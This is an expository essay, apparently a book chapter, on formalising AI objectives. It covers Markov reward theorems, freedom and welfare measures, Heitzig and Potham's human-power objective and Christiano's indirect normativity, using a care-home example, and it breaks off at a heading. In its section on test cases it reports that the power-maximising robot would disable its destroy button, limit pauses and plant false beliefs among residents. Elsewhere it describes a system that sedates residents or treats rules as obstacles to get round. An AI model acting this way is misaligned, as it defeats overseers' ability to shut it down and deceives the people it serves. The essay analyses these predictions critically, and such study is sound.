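In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a ranking of histories, and of gambles over histories, where a history is a record of everything the system observes and does. They prove that some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, is about adding the same first step to two different histories.

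Suppose a concert is better than an afternoon of television, and put the same morning before each. The fifth condition requires the gap in value between the two whole days to equal the gap between the two afternoons, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the morning. A shared beginning can shrink the gap between two futures, even to nothing, but it can't reverse their order. In symbols, if t is the first step and h is everything after it, then

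u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The exercise example violates this condition. Exercising in the afternoon is better than resting if the person rested in the morning, but worse if they exercised in the morning.

If a ranking meets only the first four conditions, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it, so the rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. The system or its designer may need to store the entire history to calculate the next reward.

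Many ordinary moral considerations break the fifth condition because they concern the past. If a carer promised the last seat on an outing to one resident yesterday, giving it to another today is worse than it would have been without the promise. Taking turns and respecting earlier consent also depend on what happened before. Breaking the condition in these ways isn't irrational, but it means the state has to include outstanding promises, whose turn it is and who has consented to what.

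No such addition to the state lets a Markov reward represent a ranking that breaks one of the other four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five conditions, including completeness, and so rules out the view that happiness and justice are incomparable. The paper recommends keeping rewards but staying open to other ways of describing goals.

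### Several goods and attitudes to risk

A designer who already knows what the system should do in every state can easily write a Markov reward, giving 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for anything else. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including suboptimal ones, because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy.

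They first consider systems with several rewards, such as one for each good or each resident. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on the expected totals only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum. Suppose a carer has one free hour a day and two residents, Ada and Ben, would each like a visit. Always visiting Ada gives them totals of 10 and 0, always visiting Ben gives 0 and 10, and tossing a coin each day gives 5 and 5 on average. Someone who judges a policy by the worse-off resident's average total will prefer the coin. With weights v and w, the three policies score 10v, 10w and 5v + 5w. The last score is halfway between the other two, so no choice of weights makes the coin score higher than both.

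The designer could instead reward each hour according to how the worse-off resident fares in that hour. This is a valid Markov reward, but it expresses a different aim. Only one resident can have the visit, so the other always goes without, and all three policies score zero.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on group preferences. Choosing a single reward can therefore settle a question of distributive justice without anyone having discussed it. Except in trivial cases, a weighted sum also cannot express strict priorities, minimum standards, or the aim of maximising one good while limiting another.

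Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Many people would take a guaranteed total of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A common way to represent this preference is to maximise the expected square root of the total, which is about 2.24 for the safe option and 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least one half, two Markov rewards can rank every possible history in the same order only if the totals of one are a linear function of the totals of the other. A second Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the square root, logarithm or other standard risk-averse transformation of the first reward's totals.

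An example without discounting shows why. If each good day adds 1 to the total, the square root of the total rises from 0 to 1 after the first good day and to 1.41 after the second. The rewards for those days should therefore be 1 and 0.41, but a Markov reward has to be the same for both if the days are otherwise alike. Adding the running total to the state solves this, because the reward can then be the new square root minus the old one.

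This remedy works for risk aversion that amounts to maximising the expected value of some function of the total. But the pattern of choices in Allais's example violates independence, so even a reward on whole histories can't represent it.

### The freedom to leave

Being able to leave the home is a freedom, even if no resident uses it. On most days nobody tries to leave, so the day goes the same way whether or not the front door would open. Skalse and Abate call aims like protecting this freedom modal, because they concern what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction always to remain able to return to the starting point.

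Two homes can have the same states and actions but differ in whether residents can leave. In both, the front door is locked and the garden gate is open, but one gate leads to the street and the other to a walled courtyard. An ordinary reward depends only on the state and the action, so it must give both homes the same score. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal aim does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the aim does not actually depend on what is possible.

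They think the first half of this result has little practical use, because someone would have to list by hand every state from which the exit can be reached, and reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has mapped. The objection has less force for a care home, because the designer can walk round the building. Even there, the list would have to account for locks and for other things that could keep a resident from leaving, such as a walking frame left upstairs, a cancelled taxi account or a sedative at lunch.

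An appendix to the paper sketches a better solution, which doesn't require anyone to list the exits. Alongside its main task, the system learns to estimate how well someone could reach the exit from each state. It then multiplies the ordinary reward by a number that is near 1 if leaving is easy and 0 if it is impossible. An hour of contentment worth 8 points would score nearly 8 in the first home and 0 in the second.

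Skalse and Abate have not implemented this method, and a care home would need to change it in two ways. Their estimate measures what the system could achieve, but the care home needs to measure the resident's freedom. If the system can wheel a resident to the street, that shouldn't count as the resident's ability to go there. The care home would also need to ensure that the ordinary reward is never negative. If a miserable hour scored −8, locking the resident in would raise the score to 0.

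### Comparing the alternatives

Each of these aims, like the 80 per cent rule for timetables, has an exact definition but doesn't fit one particular format. Proving that a Markov reward can't express an aim requires first defining the aim precisely, so these theorems are no evidence that a moral good can't be formalised.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use two terms from linguistics to distinguish an aim from its format. A reward function is syntax, and its semantics, or meaning, is a set of preferences over policies. Different reward functions can have the same meaning, just as different utility scales can. For example, a designer can add points whenever a resident's walking improves without changing which policies are best, as long as the system loses matching points whenever walking worsens. Without the penalty, the best policy might be to let the resident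 repeatedly decline and recover.

Abel and Ho's informal version of the 2021 theorem is too strong, since it implies that every finite environment contains a set of policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, Markov rewards can express every set of policies. Their distinction between what a designer wants and which notation can express it is still useful.

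There are plenty of notations to choose from. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them, working out for every pair whether one could express every ranking of policies that the other could. They argue that none is both far more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. The main options look like this in the care home:

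| Form of objective | Example | What it can express | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Points for each contented hour | Sums of scores for single steps | Ignores the past unless the state records it |
| Reward on whole histories | Exactly one exercise session a day | Any ranking of histories that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions | Long memory, and histories that rarely repeat |
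| Vector of rewards | The best yearly total for the worse-off resident | Combinations other than weighted sums | Needs a combining rule and often a special algorithm |
| Strict priorities | Safety first, with contentment breaking ties | Some rankings that no single number can represent | Lower goods hardly ever count |
| Constraints | The most contentment with at most 0.1 expected falls a month | Limits on one good while maximising another | Can break independence and continuity |
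| Temporal logic | The door stays unlocked until the resident asks otherwise | Rules using "always", "eventually" and "until" | Each history only passes or fails |

Even a reward on whole histories can't express some goals. Suppose the owners want each resident to have at least a 90 per cent chance of a family visit every month, and see no benefit in going above 90. If the reward gives visits any value, its average rises with their probability, so it ranks 95 per cent above 90. A rule applied to the average afterwards can express the threshold. Temporal logic, by contrast, can force ties between options that should be ranked. In a fully predictable home, it can't put three fixed routines in a strict order, because each one either passes or fails, so at least two must tie.

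Subramani and colleagues show that a vector of rewards can represent any numerical score that depends on how often a policy makes each transition from one state to another, if the designer can use enough rewards and choose any rule for combining them. But this requires one reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which is 100,000 rewards for a system with 100 states and 10 actions. A designer with three goods in mind would use three rewards and lose most of this generality.

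Markov rewards are popular largely because they allow dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In Abel and Ho's comparison, constraints also allow dynamic programming, but strict priorities do not. Skalse and Abate cite specialised learning algorithms for both, so a designer doesn't have to use a single reward instead. Designers of safety-critical systems may find constraints especially attractive, because people can agree on a limit such as "no more than 0.1 falls a month" more easily than on the value of a fall.

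Constraints can have odd effects under risk, however. Take the limit of 0.1 expected falls and three plans:

- Long walks: contentment 8, with 0.2 expected falls.
- Short walks: contentment 5, with 0.1 expected falls.
- No walks: contentment 1, with no falls.

Short walks rank above long walks, which break the limit. If a coin toss decides between long walks and no walks, the averages are 4.5 for contentment and 0.1 for falls, which meets the limit. The same gamble with short walks averages only 3 for contentment and 0.05 for falls. The gamble on long walks therefore ranks higher, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a case with the same structure. The constraint seems to be at fault, since a coin toss has made it acceptable to run a plan that the limit was supposed to forbid. A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to every plan the system might end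 up following, instead of to the average.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) criticises single rewards for a different reason. Philosophers distinguish between whether an act is good in some respect and whether it is right overall. Smoking a cigarette, for example, is good in that it gives pleasure but bad in that it harms health. A single reward leaves only one respect in which an act can be good, so it can't supply the reasons that explain an overall verdict. The objection is mainly about explanation, because two systems could lock the same doors on the same nights, but only one with separate rewards for health and freedom would have a record of what each decision gained and lost.

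Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer vectors, but they object to designs that put the rewards in a fixed order of priority. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise might matter more than someone else's welfare. In the care home, health should probably outweigh freedom when a confused resident is walking towards a main road, but not when the danger is catching a cold.

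A designer can allow for this by letting the weights depend on the state, for instance by giving health a weight of 0.9 beside the road and 0.2 in the garden. If the weights and the separate rewards depend only on the present state and action, the weighted sum of the rewards is also a Markov reward. The system can then use that single number to choose an action, and it needs the reward vector only to explain the choice.

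## Writing a definition of the good directly

A reward vector for the care home might have one entry for health and another for freedom, but somebody still has to decide what those entries measure. The most straightforward approach is direct specification, or stating the good itself in a formula or a set of rules. The standard method in economics is to list the properties that any acceptable measure should have, known as axioms, and work out which formulas have all of them. Economists then try the formulas on particular cases. If a formula gives an answer that nobody can accept, at least one axiom must be wrong, so they change it and start again.

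### Freedom of choice at lunch

Suppose the home wants to measure how much freedom its lunch menu gives a resident. A choice of dishes helps the resident get a meal they like, but many people also value having a choice for its own sake. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a measure of this second kind of value, so their ranking ignores how good the dishes are. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, sets out their three axioms. Applied to lunch, they are:

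- No choice: all menus with a single dish offer the same freedom.
- More choice: a menu of two dishes offers more freedom than either dish alone.
- Independence: adding the same new dish to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of dishes. Soup alone and curry alone tie by the no-choice axiom, and by independence, adding the same dishes to both keeps them tied. Swapping one dish for another therefore never changes how much freedom a menu offers. Any two menus of the same length tie, because a series of swaps turns one into the other. Soup and curry together offer more freedom than soup alone, and adding the same dishes to both menus preserves that order, so a longer menu always offers more freedom than a shorter one.

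Suppose one menu offers three soups that differ only by a pinch of pepper, and another offers soup and curry. Counting ranks the three soups higher, which is hard to believe. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive", and they blamed independence because it ignores how similar the options are. Soup alone ties with curry alone, so if a slightly more peppery soup is added to each menu, independence requires the new menus to tie as well, even though one offers two similar soups and the other offers soup and curry.

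Klemisch-Ahlert considers several repairs. One keeps independence but drops the no-choice axiom, because a life of good nourishment and basic liberties should not count the same as one of starvation and repression, even when each is the only option. Every option gets a fixed positive weight, and a menu's freedom is the sum of its options' weights. Options that are barely worth having can get low weights, but this doesn't solve the problem of the soups. The peppery soup would need a low weight to add little to a menu that already has plain soup, but then a menu with only peppery soup would offer much less freedom than one with only plain soup.

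Another repair weakens independence and gives each option a position, for instance on a scale of spiciness from 0 to 10. A new dish then adds freedom only if it lies outside the range that the menu already covers. (If there are several scales, the range is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the options.) A simpler idea is to group similar dishes and count the groups. The three measures give these results:

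| Menu, with spiciness | Number of dishes | Range of spiciness | Groups of similar dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three soups (2, 2.1, 2.2) | 3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Soup and curry (2, 8) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Soup, stew and curry (2, 5, 8) | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The range measure ranks soup and curry above the three soups, but the stew adds nothing to the score. Klemisch-Ahlert therefore also studies combinations, such as comparing ranges first and using the number of dishes to break ties. This rule puts these three menus in a sensible order, but it ranks two dishes at 2 and 8.1 above seven dishes spread evenly from 2 to 8.

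Counting groups of similar dishes gives better results here, but someone has to decide which dishes are similar. If each of forty soups has a pinch more pepper than the last, any two neighbouring soups may taste the same, although the first and the fortieth clearly taste different. Pattanaik and Xu introduced a measure of similarity in 2000, but their theory takes that measure as given.

Preferences might determine which options matter. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes a proposal by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden that a new dish adds freedom if and only if some reasonable person in the resident's position would like it best of everything on the menu. Suppose every reasonable person prefers hot soup to cold porridge. Adding soup to a menu of porridge then increases freedom, but adding porridge to a menu of soup does not. The menu with both therefore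 offers more freedom than porridge alone and the same freedom as soup alone, so soup alone offers more freedom than porridge alone. This contradicts the no-choice axiom, under which the two tie.

Pattanaik and Xu later characterised a ranking that avoids the contradiction by counting only the dishes that some reasonable person would choose from the menu. Soup alone, porridge alone and the two together then all score 1, so adding a better dish doesn't always increase freedom. Sugden argued that this is acceptable because a choice with one obviously best option hardly exercises anyone's judgement. However, if each of the three soups is some reasonable person's favourite, a menu of all three still scores 3, while a menu of soup and curry scores 2.

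Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, treat two outcomes as the same only if a person would be indifferent between them under every preference the theory allows. They describe this as a partial answer to Pattanaik and Xu's own example, in which someone who can already travel in a blue car gets the option of a red one. The two cars count as the same if nobody could care about colour, but as different if even one possible preference favours red. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) shows how much the choice of preferences matters, using a ranking that depends on a collection of possible preferences. With one collection, a menu is worth only as much as its best option, and with another, menus are ranked by their number of options. A designer who uses preferences to measure freedom therefore has to decide, without a theorem to settle the question, whose preferences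 to include.

One resident's freedom also depends on what others choose. If three residents take turns picking from three armchairs, the first has three options, the second has two and the last has one. Basteck and Lojkine define a person's menu as everything they could get by changing their own request while the other requests stay fixed. They study procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting what they want, and assume that any outcome might be a person's favourite. Under these conditions, one procedure leaves everyone at least as well off as another, and sometimes leaves someone better off, exactly when it gives everyone at least the same options and sometimes gives someone more. This result connects freedom with welfare, but it doesn't determine which resident should pick first, because any change in the order gives one person more options and another fewer.

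### Welfare and equality

To compare outcomes in which some people gain and others lose, a designer needs a rule about distribution. Suppose every resident has a welfare score above zero, and the scores are comparable between people. The following properties are a plausible starting point for judging a distribution of scores:

- It doesn't matter which resident has which score.
- Raising anyone's score is an improvement.
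- Residents whose scores stay the same don't affect the comparison.
- Doubling every score in two distributions doesn't change which is better.
- Moving some welfare from a better-off resident to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided it doesn't reverse their positions. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Together with continuity, these properties leave essentially one family of formulas, which the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970 for comparing distributions of income. For n residents with scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

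W = [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε)).

If every resident had the score W, the result would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. The number ε determines how much inequality matters. At ε = 0, W is the ordinary average, which ignores inequality and so fails the Pigou–Dalton principle. At ε = 1, where the formula for W is undefined, W is the geometric mean.

One possible plan for the year gives two residents 16 and 4, and another gives them 9 each. For the unequal plan at ε = 0.5, the square roots are 4 and 2, their average is 3, and squaring this gives W = 9.

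| ε | W for 16 and 4 | W for 9 and 9 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | Unequal |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | Neither |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | Equal |
| 2 | 6.4 | 9 | Equal |

The axioms require ε to be above 0 but don't determine its value, so choosing between 0.2 and 2, for example, is a moral judgement. When one resident has 16 and another has 4, a small gain for the worse-off resident counts 4^ε times as much as the same gain for the other. That is twice as much at ε = 0.5 and sixteen times as much at ε = 2. A designer can therefore ask the owners how much welfare they would take from the better-off resident to give the other one point. People will answer differently, but they will be disagreeing about a single number.

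Someone also has to decide what sort of life scores zero before anyone can apply the formula. The doubling property assumes that zero welfare has a definite meaning, but the zero of a scale built from gambles is arbitrary. If the designer adds 5 to every score, the tie at ε = 0.5 disappears. W is then about 14.4 for 21 and 9 but 14 for 14 and 14, so the unequal plan now ranks higher.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

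Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a similar method to construct a machine's whole objective. They call the machine the robot. A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives more of the formulas from axioms. The robot aims to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals, without trying to find out which goals they actually have. It needs a model of how the world responds to actions, a list of possible goals, and a model of how a person would behave when pursuing each of them.

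The calculation starts with one person and one goal, such as being in the garden. The person's capability C is 1 if they have reached the goal. Otherwise it is the average capability they will have one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. Heitzig and Potham give six axioms for C that leave two functions open. They choose the simplest functions to get this formula, and acknowledge that this is a pragmatic decision.

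The next step combines capabilities for different goals into one person's power. Some of the axioms are:

- All goals count equally.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes which situation gives more power.
- Moving capability from a goal the person is less likely to reach to one they are more likely to reach increases power.
- If two situations are completely independent, the power they give adds up.

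Together with continuity and independence conditions, these imply the formula I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where Σ sums over the goals and ζ is greater than 1. With ζ = 2 and no discount, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can reach each outcome with probability one half. Their sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. If ζ were 1, the two people would have equal power.

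Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits of power by this measure, which therefore ranks such menus by the number of options, as Pattanaik and Xu's measure of freedom does. If each dish is a separate goal, three near-identical soups give 1.58 bits, while a soup and a curry give 1. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure is distorted when some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But then the number of soups counted depends on how finely the robot's model distinguishes them, for example by the amount of pepper.

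Combining different people's power requires a judgement about equality. Heitzig and Potham require either the Pigou–Dalton principle or that some losses for one person can't be outweighed by any gain for another equally powerful person. They also require that adding an all-powerful person doesn't change the combined value. The result is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people, with ξ > 0. Since 2^I is in effect the number of goals a person can reach, P ranks distributions in the same order as Atkinson's formula applied to those numbers with ε = 1 + ξ.

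The remaining steps combine power over time and then over uncertain futures. Here the axioms allow formulas that favour steady power, favour peaks or are neutral. Heitzig and Potham choose those that favour steady power and certainty. In the table, t is the number of time steps from now, δ is the robot's own discount and E is a probability-weighted average.

| What the formula measures | Formula | What the designer still has to choose |
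|---|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | C = 1 if reached, otherwise γ × E[C one step later] | γ |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ | ζ and the list of goals |
| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) | ξ |
| Power over one possible future | T = −log₂ Σ δᵗ 2^(−ηP) | δ and η |
| Power over all possible futures | L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)] | ρ |

Some of these choices have large moral consequences. The 2025 version sets ξ = 1 so that the robot will not reduce one person from two options to one in order to give someone else more. With two residents who have two options each, the sum in P is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person contributes 1 and the other still contributes more than 0, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the other gains.

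This protection weakens when there are more people. With three residents who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to a single option and the others rise to five each, the sum is 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so P goes up. The 2026 version proves that gains for k other people can't outweigh the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect each resident of a 40-person home against the other 39, ξ must be at least about 5.3. A designer who copied ξ = 1 from the paper might wrongly think it protected everyone's last choice in this home.

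### How the power objective does on test cases

Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several simple situations, including one where it decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that fits their goal. With ζ = 2, a confused resident with β = 1 would get two dishes to choose from, and a resident with β = 3 would get nineteen. This improves on counting options, because extra options eventually make it harder for people to get what they want.

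In another situation, a person gives the robot an irreversible order but makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.99, the person's capability for the outcome they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice brings no further improvement because it adds delay and more chances of error. (The 2025 version states that the robot would ask twice, but under the formula in the 2026 version it would ask once.) The robot also makes binding promises about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

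The 2025 version includes a small experiment in a grid of squares, where a locked door separated a simulated person from a goal that the robot did not know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, because opening the door let the person reach more squares. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without the robot guessing what someone wants, though only in a tiny world where the list of goals was easy to write.

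Other predictions are more troubling. The more useful the robot expects its help to be, the more reason it has to prevent people from switching it off. If it can disable both a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it, it usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, since its destruction would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham also simulate a case where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Each working button adds one bit, because the person can press it or not, but a pause removes ten bits while it lasts. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven.

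The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other. For example, the care-home system could tell each resident that all the others had agreed to be quiet after ten, if believing this would help everyone sleep. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and suggest penalising differences between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts, which is the revision stage of the method. But for both the buttons and the false beliefs, they say it is unclear whether the behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power by their measure. This is a weak defence, because we test a measure on cases to find out whether it leaves out something that matters.

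The axiom that all goals count equally also leaves out much of what the care home's owners want. The ability to spend the night on a cold floor adds as much to a resident's power as the ability to spend it in bed. Health matters only because illness and death put goals out of reach, and contentment doesn't matter at all. Heitzig and Potham chose this axiom to explore whether a machine with no information about people's actual goals can still be safe and useful. Their objective has some appeal as a definition of freedom, but it would be a poor definition of everything a care home is for.

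### Simple theories taken literally

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that no moral theory so far devised would be safe to hand to an extremely powerful machine. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that gives its listener fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe. The genie has enormous power and follows the exact wording of the principles, without common sense. They argue that a sufficiently advanced machine would be similar, and consider what it would do with several theories:

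- Maximise pleasure. According to some neuroscientists, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. The machine could alter people's brains so that lying motionless on the ground received as much of this gloss as possible.
- Minimise suffering. The machine could painlessly kill everyone.
- Satisfy people's desires. One person's desires are often inconsistent, and different people's desires conflict. It may be easier to make everyone want only to lie on the ground than to build a world that meets the desires they have now.
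- Obey rules such as "do not harm humans". The designer would have to define "harm" and "humans", and sometimes every available action harms someone. If the rules were separate from the machine's goals, it would treat them as obstacles and look for ways round them.

A care-home system could go wrong in the same way without such powers. If its only objective were residents' contentment, it might score higher by putting sedatives in their tea than by arranging outings to the seaside.

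Muehlhauser and Helm concede that they can't show that every theory would fail, and list more than a dozen that they had no space to test. One is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, as Atkinson's formula does. It probably wouldn't help much here, because the extra weight affects how a good is shared out but can't correct a mistake about what the good is. If the welfare score measured only pleasure, a machine maximising W would give everyone the same enormous dose of pleasure.

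Muehlhauser and Helm's argument makes a strong case against theories that promote one simple quantity and ignore everything else, but it doesn't show that no exact function could work. Readers reject these theories because they can see that a world of people lying blissfully on the ground is worse than many alternatives. That is a comparison between outcomes, and an objective that got all such comparisons right would pass the test. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude only that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommend defining the machine's goals by what people would want under better conditions, such as having more information.

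In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and were then asked for their reasons. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking. Very few participants noticed, and the others readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. If people can be this wrong about a choice they made moments earlier, the principles they offer for their moral judgements may be unreliable too. Anyone who writes axioms therefore has good reason to test them on many particular cases, although judgements about cases can also be mistaken.

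The formulas for freedom, equality and power are as short as the theories that Muehlhauser and Helm reject, but each relies on information it doesn't contain. Counting groups of similar dishes requires someone to judge which dishes are similar, and a kitchen with 1,000 recipes has 499,500 pairs to compare. Atkinson's formula needs a welfare score for every resident, and Heitzig and Potham's needs a list of goals and a model of human behaviour. These inputs can contain most of the complexity of the good. The axioms restrict how the inputs combine, but a formula with good axioms is still a bad objective if the welfare scores are bad.

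### McDowell's argument that morality cannot be codified

The philosopher John McDowell raised a more fundamental objection in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person can see what a situation requires, and that this ability doesn't consist in applying rules. However carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, a carer who respects privacy knocks and waits for an answer, but goes straight in after hearing a fall. The carer may also go in without waiting if the resident is deaf, unless that resident has asked for a flashing light, and so on. Good carers deal with new cases like these without consulting a list of exceptions.

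McDowell supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. Even continuing the series 2, 4, 6 by adding two depends on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way. The rule can't supply that sense, because any instruction for applying it would also need interpreting. McDowell concludes that it is a mistake to expect moral understanding to rest on a formula that anyone could apply without sharing the outlook behind it.

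If McDowell is right, every written code will fail in some case, but an exact function could still exist. His view even gives some support to the idea that one does. If a virtuous person can see what each situation requires, then each situation has a correct response, or perhaps several acceptable ones. Pairing every fully described situation with its acceptable responses gives an exact function. The answer to the first of the four questions, whether any exact function captures the good, would then be yes, at least for the good that concerns how to act.

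Whether the function has a finite definition is more controversial. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so there must be some pattern for them to learn. A defender of McDowell can reply that only someone who shares human concerns can see the pattern. That would make it very hard to write the definition in neutral terms, but it doesn't rule out a long definition that nobody could understand. For example, a face-recognition network reproduces people's judgements of likeness without sharing their interest in faces.

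Wittgenstein's point is stronger for new cases. Any finite set of examples fits many functions, and a machine might continue the pattern in a way that no human would. Muehlhauser and Helm retell a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well on the first photographs but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks had been taken on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the network had learned an exact function that detected the weather instead of tanks.

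On a more radical reading of McDowell, the correct response to a truly new situation isn't settled until people have extended their moral practice to cover it. No complete function would exist yet, so even an unlimited definition written today would have gaps. This reading would rule out a final formula for respecting privacy, but a definition could still cover the cases that practice has already settled, and people could add to it as new ones come up.

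## Defining the good by a procedure that would find it

People respond to new moral cases by thinking, arguing, and sometimes changing their minds. A designer could define the good as whatever that process would conclude if it went well, without knowing the conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

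An exact definition can pick out something that nobody can fully compute, such as perfect play in chess. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). People still know a good deal about this number. The prime number theorem implies that about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ whole numbers below the limit is prime, and there are more primes below 2^(2^100) than below 2^(2^99).

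Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, which comes from the blog of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the same idea for value. If w is a possible world, then

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The care home's owners could pick a carer everyone trusts and define the value of a possible year at the home as the mark out of 100 that this carer would give it after unlimited study and thought. Nobody knows what mark most years would get, but the owners can be confident that a year with the residents locked in their bedrooms would get a lower mark than one with the garden open on dry days.

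The same approach works for actions, with U′(a) defined as how good I would judge the action a to be after the same reflection. Actions are easier to think about than whole worlds, and this version also postpones some hard questions, such as how to assign probabilities to worlds and what it means for an action to bring one about. The person reflecting has to predict an action's consequences, but only about as well as the machine can. If the machine can't foresee a benefit of unlocking the door, that benefit can't guide its choice under either definition.

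### Christiano's formalisation

Words like "judge" and "idealised" are not yet mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to replace them with mathematical objects. The construction has three parts:

1. The person. Someone records detailed data about one person's brain. H is the model that a brute-force search through possible programs would find to explain the data. It takes in what the person would see and hear, and gives out what the person would do.
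2. The setting. T is a simple virtual environment in which H can write programs and see the results, with no limit on time or memory. An exact description of an ordinary programming language with unlimited memory is enough to define it.
3. The output. H works in T for as long as necessary and then submits a number between 0 and 1. That number is U, and the machine tries to make it as high as possible.

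A utility function should give different scores to different outcomes. A single number can still guide a machine if it depends on what the machine does, as an exam mark depends on the pupil's answers. With unlimited computing power, the person in T could simulate whole universes, find the one that contains the machine, look at what the machine does there and choose the number accordingly.

Early on, the person could use the unlimited computing power to create pleasant surroundings and company, such as copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds like Earth. This community could then spend centuries on moral philosophy. However, a program that never finishes would leave the person stuck. T could stop any program that runs for more than a million years, but the community will eventually want to run programs without a limit, so no such rule removes the risk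 completely.

Nobody has to run the procedure, because H and T are mathematical objects and the machine only needs reasonable beliefs about what H would submit. Suppose the machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to the community scoring a year of locked bedrooms at 0.1, and a 5 per cent probability to its scoring it at 0.9. The expected score is 0.14. If a year with the garden open is equally likely to get 0.6 or 0.8, its expected score is 0.7, so the machine should open the garden. The general argument is that if people can tell that U would give a low score to something, such as torture, then a machine that can follow any reasoning people can follow will be able to reach the same conclusion.

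If the construction works, the answers to two of the four questions about formalising a good look better. The definition is finite, since it consists of a file of brain data and a short description of T, and someone with the data could write it without knowing what is good. The construction does not affect whether the number is the right one.

Christiano claims only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of to meet a "not terrible" standard, meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences when a machine pursues it without caveats. He does not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The standard is low, but none of the theories that Muehlhauser and Helm tried on their Golem Genie met it.

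The definition of H may be the weakest part. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano 2011) had already described a problem with using the simplest program that fits what a person does. If the universe is deterministic and its laws are short, the best program may be little more than a description of the universe. Such a program would reproduce everything the person actually did, but it would not isolate the person, and it might have no input for what the person would see in T. H would then be exactly defined but would not represent the person.

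### Coherent extrapolated volition

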